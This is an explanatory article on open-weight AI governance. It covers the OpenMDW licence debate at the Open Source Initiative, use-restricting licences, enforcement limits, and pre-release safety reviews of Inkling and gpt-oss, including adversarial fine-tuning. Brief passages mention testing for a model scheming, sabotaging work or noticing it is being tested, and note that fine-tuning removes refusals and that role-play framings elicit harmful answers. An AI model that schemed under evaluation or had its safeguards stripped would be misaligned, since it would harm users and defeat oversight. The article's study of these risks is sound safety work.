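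The next clause ends all of a user's rights if they bring, continue or voluntarily join a lawsuit claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright. It applies no matter whom they sue, and the only exception is for people responding to a corresponding lawsuit that someone else started. Version 1.0 mentioned only patents, which is the main difference between the two versions.

The licence places no restrictions on outputs, so the customer in the fraud example could copy, sell or alter the letters without breaching it. The clause on outputs is a reaction to companies that tried to control what users did with a model's text, for example by forbidding them to train other models on it.

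The licence ends with disclaimers stating that the provider supplies the materials "as is" and accepts no liability for claims or damages. The user is "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights, obtaining any consents and investigating the materials. Most of these terms are common in software licences, but clearing rights is a much larger task for a model, which may have been trained on millions of works without their creators being asked.

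### Who has adopted it

The Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation introduced the OpenMDW licence in 2025. That June, Winslow (2025) wrote in *OpenMDW license* that the Linux Foundation wanted to see wider use before asking the Open Source Initiative to review the licence. On 28 May 2026, with version 1.1, the Linux Foundation announced that Nvidia, the largest adopter, would use it for future releases in four model families, including its Nemotron language models.

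By the end of August, the steward of the OpenMDW licence had counted 48 releases or groups of related models from 12 publishers, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post on the licence's own blog. They include models for weather, surgery, driving and translation as well as language. Nvidia published 30 of the 48. The American startups Arcee AI and Poolside have used version 1.1 of the licence, while ByteDance, IBM and the Beijing Academy of AI published models under version 1.0.

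These are well-known publishers, but 48 groups is a tiny part of what is on Hugging Face. The steward did not count copies and compressed versions made by other people, so the number of individual files under the licence is higher. Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* says the drafters want OpenMDW to become the de facto standard for permissive model releases. The licence is some way from that and depends heavily on one chipmaker.

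### The fight over the termination clause

The Open Source Initiative reviews licences in public. Anyone can comment on a mailing list, a committee makes a recommendation and the board votes. The process is usually quiet. According to its minutes, the board rejected a Russian licence at a 2026 meeting because it was only a translation of one already approved.

OpenMDW drew far more interest. Dolan submitted it on 13 August 2026, and the first objection arrived within an hour. The Open Source Initiative's archive shows 102 messages on the list that month, most of them about OpenMDW.

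Richard Fontana of Red Hat, a former member of the Initiative's board, raised that first objection. Fontana (2026) pointed out that well-known licences such as Apache 2.0 penalise people for filing patent lawsuits but not copyright lawsuits. The difference matters to programmers who believe that AI companies trained models on their code without respecting its licence. Under OpenMDW-1.1, a programmer who sues over a model would lose the right to use both the model and any ordinary code that came with it.

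Dolan answered that this was deliberate. Model publishers face their greatest legal risk from copyright, because they build models from large amounts of other people's work. Smith (2026), who chairs the Initiative's licence committee, mentioned in the same thread that there are now more than 100 lawsuits over AI training in the United States alone. Dolan argued that nobody should be able to rely on a licence for a model while telling a court that the model is unlawful. People can still sue and win damages or an order stopping distribution, but they must give up their own permission under the licence while they do so.

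Dolan also wrote that the idea came from Nvidia's earlier model licence, and that corporate lawyers had asked for the change after version 1.0. Other companies' licences go further. Llama's, for example, can end if a user sues over the model's outputs, while OpenMDW's clause covers only the materials themselves. Dolan presented the clause as part of what it took to persuade companies to publish models with no restrictions on use.

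Much of the argument then focused on precedent. Several approved licences, including one of Mozilla's, end a user's copyright permission after a patent lawsuit, so a penalty this severe was not new. A copyright claim was a more unusual trigger, and Phipps (2026) had seen no evidence of an approved licence in which one ended anyone's rights. The next day Dolan cited such a licence, the OCLC Research Public License 2.0, which ends when a user sues a contributor for any "intellectual property infringement". He admitted that he was not familiar with it and doubted that many people on the list were either. It is a real precedent, but poor evidence of what the open-source community accepts, because it is obscure and nobody had thought of it for a week of debate.

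The lawyer Pamela Chestek made the most convincing objection, in a message that Dolan quoted and answered. A company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, but it infringes copyright only by copying something. The clause therefore penalises an innocent copyright owner for suing over copying that the publisher chose to do, perhaps knowing it was illegal. Chestek called this "antithetical to open source principles".

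Dolan replied that a programmer with a genuine claim would not want to keep using a model that had copied their work, and could choose from many others. For that person, he wrote, "the provision costs nothing they actually want". He said the clause was really aimed at parties like SCO, a company that claimed rights in the Linux kernel while still distributing it and demanding payment from its users.

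The comparison with SCO fits a company that sues to collect fees, but Dolan understates the burden on other claimants. A small company may have built its product on Nemotron before learning that Nemotron contains its code. It would have to replace the model before filing its claim, which could take years to resolve. Fleming (2026) pointed out that claimants also could no longer run the model to gather evidence once they joined a lawsuit, so they would have to collect it all before filing. A court might order the publisher to provide access, but claimants could not count on it.

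Another participant had helped start lawsuits for BusyBox, a set of small programs that many manufacturers put in their devices without following its open-source licence. In *For Approval*, the participant asked what would have happened if that licence had contained a similar clause. A manufacturer that had contributed code to BusyBox could have responded to a lawsuit by ending the project's right to distribute that code. The project would have had to choose between enforcing its licence and publishing its own software.

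Dolan rejected an exception for people enforcing open-source licences in good faith, because every claimant would say they qualified. That is a fair point about drafting, but the BusyBox problem remains. David Rudin (2026) defended the clause on broader grounds. He argued that a licence covering several kinds of rights is a single agreement, so a user who attacks part of it should not keep the rest.

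### Two other disputes, and no decision yet

The objectors also disliked the paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights. Chestek (2026) thought a court might read it as a duty that no user of a large model could perform, which would allow "termination at the licensor's whim". Dolan replied that the paragraph only allocates risk, and that Apache 2.0 has similar wording. Chestek suggested the wording "It is recommended that you" instead, and was open to approving version 1.0 if the Foundation fixed this.

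The Foundation was willing to explain its reading in an FAQ, but Dolan pointed out that new wording would not apply to models already published, because they keep their original licence text. A steward cannot correct those copies of the licence, just as a developer cannot correct weights that people have already downloaded.

The other dispute was about how to judge a licence. Dolan argued that the Open Source Definition does not address lawsuits that end a licence, so anyone who objected to the clause should propose changing the definition. Fontana answered that the Initiative's rules also require a licence to "provide software freedom", and that reviewers can reject one on that ground without finding a specific breach of the definition. As he remembered it, the Initiative adopted this language because clever drafters kept insisting that it had to approve anything the definition's ten points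 did not forbid.

Smith wrote that AI licences face the same standard as others, except that the Initiative also checks them against its Open Source AI Definition. Smith also asked the objectors to explain how a "software freedom" test would work. Fontana replied in *For Approval* that the Initiative had already used the idea of software freedom to explain some decisions, though it had never set out a formal test. He also opposed any looser standard for AI. OpenMDW covers code as well as weights, so he argued that a developer could use it for an ordinary program.

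The Open Source Initiative's board planned to meet on 24 September, but none of Nick Vidal's posts on the Initiative's site between 8 October and 2 December 2026 announces a decision on OpenMDW, so it was probably still pending. The Initiative has little experience with AI licences. In December 2025 the board described another family, ModelGo, as the first "serious" open source AI licence it had received, according to the Initiative's *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025). ModelGo was on its third resubmission by August.

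Nobody in this discussion proposed that a user should lose the licence for harming people. OpenMDW-1.1 would let a fraudster keep using the model but end the rights of a novelist who sued over the training data. This is consistent with the licence's purpose, which is to make sharing legally safe for publishers. Approval of the licence, if it comes, would therefore give the public no information about whether a model is safe.

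### Should a licence choose between uses?

No RAIL licence could pass the same review, because both of the Initiative's definitions rule out limits on use, such as BLOOM's bans on medical and police work. Better drafting would not help, since restricting use is their purpose. Llama's licence fails both for restricting use and for its treatment of very large companies.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor et al., 2022) makes the case for banning certain uses of a model in its licence, starting from the position of a developer who knows the model's faults. Many organisations had published ethical guidelines for AI, but these were hard to enforce, so the paper proposed using licences to turn them into legal conditions. A developer who would refuse to sell a face-recognition system to an oppressive police force may reasonably not want to give it one either.

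Developers may also know about a danger before lawmakers do. A licence that bans automated decisions about people's legal rights could protect someone in a country with no law on the subject. A licence can also help an employee who objects to a risky project, because "the licence forbids it" is an easier argument to win in a company than "I think this is wrong". Some of the volunteers who worked on BLOOM might have stayed away if the project had placed no conditions on how others used the model.

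These are good reasons for wanting bans, but the bans also have drawbacks, mostly for people who read licences. BLOOM works in 46 human languages, some of which few other models support. A clinic that wanted a chatbot to explain common illnesses in one of these languages would have to give up the idea or ignore the licence, which a criminal would do without hesitation. The more everyday activities a licence forbids, the more useful work it prevents.

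Bans also add up, so a developer who combines three models with different lists of banned uses has to obey all three lists. Some terms are vague enough for lawyers to disagree about. BLOOM's licence, for example, forbids using the model to "disparage" others, which might cover satire. Contractor's idea works best with a short list of serious harms that nearly everyone would recognise, but most of those are already crimes, so the ban adds little except that the licensor can object too.

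### How restrictions disappear between Hugging Face and GitHub

A ban can influence honest users only if they know about it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 study by James Jewitt and colleagues, traced how licences changed as datasets went into models and models went into applications. It used licence information for 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and for 140,000 projects on GitHub, where programmers publish software.

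In 35.5% of cases where a model was built into an application, the developer dropped restrictive clauses by publishing the application under a permissive licence. The original terms still apply in law, because developers cannot give away rights they never had. But the next person sees an MIT licence and has no reason to check the original model's licence for forbidden uses. In the fraud example, the marketing firm might never have learned that it was supposed to include a ban in its contracts.

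The study measures how often licence conditions were lost, but it doesn't measure harm, and nearly everyone who dropped a clause may have gone on to do something harmless. It also covers only openly published applications, which leaves out companies' private products. A company with a legal department may be more careful, though nobody outside can check.

Much of the problem seems to come from carelessness rather than evasion. The researchers built a prototype that turned almost 200 licence clauses into rules a computer can check, and found that it could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. A hub could run a similar check when someone uploads a model. This would help people who want to comply, but someone intent on fraud could still remove the licence and upload the model under another name.

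Licence labels on a model hub can be wrong. According to the OpenMDW blog's count, the page for one of the Beijing Academy of AI's models at times named a different licence from the one in the model's files. Both licences were presumably meant to let people use the model freely, so the mistake did little harm. But if the files contained a RAIL licence, which bans certain uses, and the page named a permissive one, anyone who relied on the page would miss all of the bans.

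A use policy published beside a permissive licence, like the one for Apertus, is even easier to leave out when redistributing a model than the bans in a RAIL licence, because leaving out those bans breaches the licence.

### Does anyone own the weights?

A developer who finds a breach then has to persuade a court. For ordinary software, there is established precedent. In 2008 a United States appeals court decided in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that someone who ignores the conditions of an open-source licence can be liable for copyright infringement. The BusyBox lawsuits relied on the same principle. It applies to software because copyright protects the code that programmers write.

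A training program sets a model's weights automatically, and the developer does not choose any individual number. Copyright in the United States protects only works with a human author and some creativity, and effort and expense alone are not enough. A developer could still argue that people choose the data, the architecture and the training method, and that those choices shape the weights.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, published in late 2024, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley concluded that copyright probably does not cover most weights or outputs, so it is unclear whether there is anything to license. British law, however, treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author when there is no human author. A developer might therefore have a stronger copyright claim to the same file in Britain than in the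 United States.

If copyright does not cover a model, the developer can still argue that the user agreed to a contract. This is easiest with Llama, because Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download from the official page. It is much harder when someone gets a copy from a friend or a re-upload and never accepts any terms. Henderson and Lemley warn that American courts may refuse to enforce such contracts when developers use them to recreate the control that copyright law withholds.

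These doubts affect permissive licences too. If nobody owns the weights, a user who strips out every notice may have done nothing unlawful. OpenMDW's termination clause also wouldn't stop a claimant from using the weights, because no permission would be needed. The penalty would fall mainly on the code and documents that came with them, which is the part of the clause Fontana objected to first.

### What enforcement would take

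Even if a court accepts that the licence is valid, the developer in the fraud example still has to find the customer, who may be using a false name in another country. It then has to prove that its model wrote the letters, which is difficult because there are hundreds of similar models and text does not normally show which one wrote it. It also has to show what it lost, and a developer that gives its model away has no lost sales to claim. The people who were defrauded are not parties to the licence, so they cannot normally sue under it.

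The developer could instead ask a court to order the user to stop using the model. Someone already risking prison for fraud has little reason to fear such an order. It would work against the marketing firm, because the firm wants to stay in business. The licence is again more useful for disciplining companies than for stopping criminals.

Many developers could not afford to enforce their licences. Meta has lawyers in every large market, while a university laboratory may rely on a single legal office that also handles employment contracts and building leases. Now that the BigScience project has ended, it is unclear who would pay to enforce the use restrictions in BLOOM's licence.

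Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly broke model terms, but that no developer had gone to court for damages or an order to make them stop. The only enforcement they found was companies suspending accounts on their own services. A company can suspend an account in minutes without proving a breach in court, but only when it runs the model itself.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used an early version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Meta's policy forbids military use, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but the researchers already had the weights.

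A few days later Meta announced that it would let American government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for national security. Meta could make this exception because it decides what the policy bans and who is exempt. The American contractors needed the permission because their lawyers would have checked the policy, but the researchers in China had used Llama without permission.

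## Who checks a model before its weights are published, and by what test?

A licence cannot stop someone who ignores it, so a developer's best chance to prevent misuse comes before it publishes the weights. Until then it can retrain the model, offer it only through a monitored service or keep it private. But developers share no standard for what to test or which results should stop a release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Each company designs its own review, and Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI have described theirs in enough detail to compare.

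### Inkling: three kinds of test

Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup led by Mira Murati, published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026 under Apache 2.0. The model accepts text, images and sound. It has 975 billion parameters, and even its compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's most powerful processors, so few people could run it at home.

Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling in three ways, according to its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Its own staff ran the first set of tests. Some measured the model's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Others checked its response to a wide range of harmful requests, including when it worked as an agent with tools. The staff also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in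 text, images and audio, to check that the model didn't refuse harmless requests too.

Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for ordinary misuse that broke the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, sabotage its work or notice that someone was testing it.

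The third part was a fine-tuning study, meant to estimate the most harm someone could do with Inkling. Ordinary safety scores cannot measure this. Inkling scored 78% on FORTRESS, a benchmark that includes harmful requests. That was the highest score of the six open models listed in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36%. Such scores help a company choose a model for a chatbot, but someone planning a crime can train the model to stop refusing. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models. Thinking Machines therefore also tested versions of Inkling with its refusals suppressed.

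The company itself concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and it also made the release decision. According to the model card, Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play or phrased indirectly, and the company advises businesses that use it to add their own filters.

Testing did affect the timing of a smaller model, Inkling-Small. Willison wrote in *Inkling* (2026) that Thinking Machines was still testing it and would publish the weights only when it had finished. They came out on 30 July, two weeks after Inkling's, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Willison also found Inkling's model card much shorter than he expected from an American laboratory. The fuller account of the review appeared on 31 July, after both models were available to download, so nobody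 outside the company could have used it to object before release.

### gpt-oss: playing the attacker

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, citing safety concerns. It published the two gpt-oss models on 5 August, with an account of what it had checked.

OpenAI's internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a level called "High" for dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, did not reach High in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in speeding up AI research.

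The company then had to consider how others might alter the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the part of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They made private versions of gpt-oss that were as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Overall, these versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the altered model had not reached High in either field.

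OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not. On most tests, at least one existing open model already did about as well. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a little new biological capability. They did not fine-tune the existing models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them, which would make the addition from gpt-oss look larger than it was.

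### What the outside experts changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its worst-case method: METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities in AI systems; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. SecureBio also ran its own tests on the model.

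The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. It replaced an outdated virology test and added a new one based on unpublished laboratory procedures, which models could not have seen in training. It clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources. It also began to report refusals separately from questions the model was unable to answer, which matters because fine-tuning can remove a refusal much more easily than it can add a missing ability.

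One of the urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to drop ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The reason given for dropping it was that it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap. METR (2025) points out that o3 had beaten human experts in three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. Whether a model counted as High might therefore depend largely on that one result.

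METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for that judgement. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see how OpenAI tested the model, but not what score would have stopped the release.

The terms of METR's review were also narrow. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR did not consider what would happen if, for example, a well-funded biology company retrained gpt-oss for its own research and then published the result. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its public statement to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed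 a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

### Where the marginal-risk test comes from

Both companies applied the marginal-risk test, which asks how much danger a release would add to what is already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) strongly influenced developers' use of this test. The paper's 25 authors included academics and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, all of which publish open models.

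They were responding to studies that showed an open model doing something alarming and stopped there. A language model may give accurate information about dangerous viruses, for example, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model may not have made an attack any easier. To find out, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a procedure in six steps, adapted from computer security:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
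2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete, but added that the studies might still be right about the danger.

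The procedure does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had fine-tuned open image generators to depict particular individuals, and anyone could use the fine-tuned models without skill, in some cases on a phone. The researchers judged the marginal risk from software that finds security flaws automatically to be low, because defenders could use it too and there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models.

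That second judgement was reasonable in February 2024 but is less sound now. Thinking Machines cites the closed model Claude Mythos Preview, which by April 2026 had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and written working attacks without human guidance. An open model with the same ability would need a fresh assessment.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the test is "not a complete framework for making release decisions", because it does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or count what people lose if the developer withholds the model. It also cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

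### How every release can pass while the risk grows

The answer also depends on what the developer compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology people had in 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It found that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. Inkling's review and OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models both used a post-AI baseline.

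Suppose that without AI, an unskilled attacker has a 2% chance of carrying out a serious crime. A rule allows a developer to publish a model if it raises that chance to no more than one percentage point above what it is with the best open model already out. Five companies then publish models in turn.

| Release (all figures invented) | Attacker's chance before | Attacker's chance after | Added by this release | Added since before AI | Passes the rule? |
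|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 2.8% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points | Yes |
| B | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.8 points | 1.6 points | Yes |
| C | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | Yes |
| D | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.8 points | 3.2 points | Yes |
| E | 5.2% | 6.0% | 0.8 points | 4.0 points | Yes |

Every model passes, yet the attacker's chance has tripled without any cheating or measurement error. Release C would have failed if the rule had instead capped the total increase over the pre-AI level at two points.

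The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and says that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure additions to it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the last one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

During the review of gpt-oss, OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. When two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that they were competitive with its fine-tuned version. This made gpt-oss look safer to release, although the model itself had not changed.

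*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that risk rises faster with more developers, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month raise it by 10%. That holds only if each new model is more capable than the one before. If ten companies publish equally capable models in the same week, an attacker gains little from the other nine. But the post is right that a company can get a large increase in risk past the test by dividing it into small ones.

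Comparison with competitors can also weaken safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if one company relaxes its precautions, many others may do the same at once, each reasoning that its own caution no longer makes a difference. That reasoning is wrong for some harms, such as bad health advice, where a model does more damage the more people use it, whatever its rivals do.

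### Is there still a case for the test?

Defenders of the marginal-risk test can point out that refusing a single release may achieve little. In the invented example, if the developer of D holds its model back, attackers lose 0.8 points but still have C, while hospitals, small companies and researchers lose a better model. One developer cannot bring the baseline down. This supports using the test to decide whether to release one model, but it is a weak argument for basing an industry-wide rule on the test, because a rule that applied to every developer could have stopped the sequence at C.

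An attacker's chance of success, and with it the baseline, may fall even as models get better if banks, laboratories and software companies improve their defences between releases. The *International AI Safety Report* makes this point, and Thinking Machines bases its release policy on it. Under that policy, a model that is too risky to publish today may be safe enough once defenders have had time to prepare.

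Thinking Machines also says that finding that a model does not advance the most dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". For Inkling, it also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. These additions are sensible, because a model that is no more capable than its predecessor can still do more harm if many more people can use it. But the company's final conclusion was still a comparison with other open models, and such a comparison cannot show when the whole group has become too dangerous.

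OpenAI's approach was better designed in this respect because it combined the comparison with a fixed threshold that gpt-oss had to stay below. A fixed threshold would have caught release C. But it works as a public safeguard only if outsiders know it, because a company can quietly move a threshold nobody else has seen. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next, or at least to share any changes before testing begins.

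Older industries usually start from a tolerable level of risk, judged by how likely and how severe the harm is, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). There is still no agreed level for open weights. The newest proposal, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. It proposes that open models trigger closer scrutiny at a lower level of ability than closed ones, because the developer cannot monitor or withdraw them after release. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open weights.

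### More choices than open or closed

A company that finds a model too risky to publish need not lock it away. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose that access should depend on how safe the developer can show the model to be:

- Most models would stay open for anyone to download.
- If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data.
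- Other researchers could work with a risky model in a "sandbox", a controlled system that lets them run experiments without receiving the weights.
- If no arrangement made a model safe enough, the developer would not release it at all.

They want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons, because formal international standards take too long. Their main evidence that companies should not set their own thresholds is that, in 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons and added protections, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on a general index of ability. The authors acknowledge that the index did not measure help with weapons, so the contrast shows that two companies can treat models of similar general ability very differently, but does not prove that DeepSeek's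 model was as dangerous.

Approved downloads are the weakest part of the scheme. Meta tried them with the first LLaMA model in 2023, and the weights were soon circulating publicly. A sandbox is safer because the weights never leave it, but it costs money to run, and researchers can do only what its operator allows. The proposal also leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to the institutes.

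Thinking Machines treats similar arrangements as stages in releasing a single model. Defenders would get early access through a monitored service, selected researchers could examine the model more closely, and the public would use a monitored version before anyone could download the weights. In one stage, customers could fine-tune the model on the company's own machines. The company already sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage, or what should stop it, and has promised a more detailed framework.

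### What a community project can afford

Few volunteer groups could copy either company's review. A worst-case study on the scale OpenAI assumed needs a seven-figure computing budget and specialists in biology and hacking. A small model may not need such a study, since it is less likely to be dangerous. But a group that used a donated supercomputer to train a model as capable as Inkling would face much the same questions as Thinking Machines, with far less money.

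EleutherAI, the grassroots group behind the Pythia models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried a cheaper approach that does not rely on refusals. Their paper *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model is harder to misuse if it was never trained on dangerous material.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats removed. A program searched every document for listed terms. In some versions, a small AI model then read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors and added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

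The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests, but much worse on questions about the removed subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about those subjects. Earlier protections, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement at more than tenfold.

The study has important limits:

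- The models were small, handled only text and had no training as chatbots. The researchers measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, not with real attempts to make one.
- A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences in the study withstood an attack that combined supplied information with fine-tuning.
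- Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general behaviour such as writing abuse, which a model can learn from almost anything.
- An attacker who can manage a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably afford thousands more. The researchers think that good data would be harder to obtain. The benchmark they used, with its accompanying documents, had cost its makers more than $200,000.

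Thinking Machines points out that a stronger model might also deduce what the filter had removed. A milder filter may achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology in several of the datasets it used for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on what the model could do. The two projects used different models and methods, so this does not prove that a filter has to be strict, but it is a reason not to assume that every filter will help.

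The project still depended on outside resources. The company CoreWeave donated the processors that EleutherAI used to develop its filters, the Institute's researchers led the attempts to break the models, and those tests ran on a British research supercomputer. But another group would not have to repeat all of this work, because O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models. They withheld the documents they had removed because the collection could have helped someone with bad intentions.

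Filtering has to happen before training, so it cannot help a volunteer who discovers a danger the week before publication. Someone still needs the authority to delay the release, but Özcan and colleagues complain that projects like EleutherAI's typically have no formal process for release decisions.

### Advice without a veto

Outside testers can find faults that a developer missed and persuade it to test again. They can also refuse to take part, which might embarrass a company that wants to advertise an independent review. The reviewers of gpt-oss improved the evidence that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group saw. But if METR had thought the model too dangerous to publish, it could not have stopped OpenAI, and its nondisclosure agreement might have made it hard to warn anyone else.

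METR's role was closer to that of a developer commenting on a Linux mailing list than to that of a maintainer, who can refuse a change outright. OpenAI gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected, as a kernel contributor does when answering comments. On the mailing list, however, everyone can read the exchange and a maintainer decides whether the contributor's answer is good enough, whereas OpenAI, which had built gpt-oss, judged its own answers.

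A developer could give outside testers the power to block a release, as a kernel maintainer can reject a patch, by agreeing in advance to keep the weights private until the testers approved. A government could also require this. The testers would have more responsibility than a kernel maintainer, because if they approved a dangerous model by mistake, nobody could withdraw it once its weights were published.

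## What can anyone do once the weights are out?

Nobody can recall published weights, but several people and companies can still influence who finds a model, who runs it and how safely.

| Who | What they can still do | What is out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Delete its own page, warn users, publish better weights | Copies that other people hold |
| A model hub | Label, restrict or remove pages, suspend accounts | Downloaded files and copies on other sites |
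| A cloud host, which runs the model for customers | Filter requests, replace the model, close accounts | Anyone who runs the model themselves |
| The maker of a derivative model | Repeat the fine-tuning on corrected weights, withdraw its own version | The original and everyone else's derivatives |
| A deployer, which builds the model into a product or service | Add filters, limit the tools the model can use, switch to another model | Use outside its own product |

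Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the developers of open models often have no practical way to detect or correct misuse by others. Cloud hosts are better placed to act, especially with the largest models. Few people own enough processors to run a model as large as Inkling, so most of its users would lose access if the main hosts dropped it. Dropping a small model would have less effect, because people can run it on a laptop without a host.

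### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In April 2024 Microsoft Research Asia published a language model called WizardLM-2, and Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The researchers apologised in a post on 16 April, which Android Authority reproduced. They said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which Microsoft required before any release, because they had not released a model for months and were unfamiliar with the new process.

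A news report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* says Microsoft had a Deployment Safety Board that had to approve every model and tested whether it would, for example, create violent or disturbing content. But the researchers were evidently able to upload the weights without going through the board. The mistake would have been much harder to make if the board alone could publish from the team's accounts.

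Several people had already downloaded the model, and they put copies back on the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a cloud host, had also put the model online. It published its own tests in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, and explained that it offered the model as an experiment under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and planned to keep changing the model behind that name as better ones appeared. A host can therefore replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, which a developer cannot do for people who have downloaded the weights.

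Microsoft had withdrawn its endorsement of WizardLM-2, but people with copies could still use the model. Withdrawing an endorsement has some effect, because a cautious company will not build a product on a model that its maker has disowned. But this withdrawal gave users little idea of the danger. The model had been released without the test, so someone with a copy could not tell whether it was harmful. A developer in this position can help more by publishing what it knows about the fault, which versions have it, and whether users should stop running the model or can rely on a filter.

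### How Hugging Face moderates models

Hugging Face's content policy bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. According to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by the terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, users must also take steps before uploading to reduce the risk that someone will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises consent, including people's consent to how others represent them.

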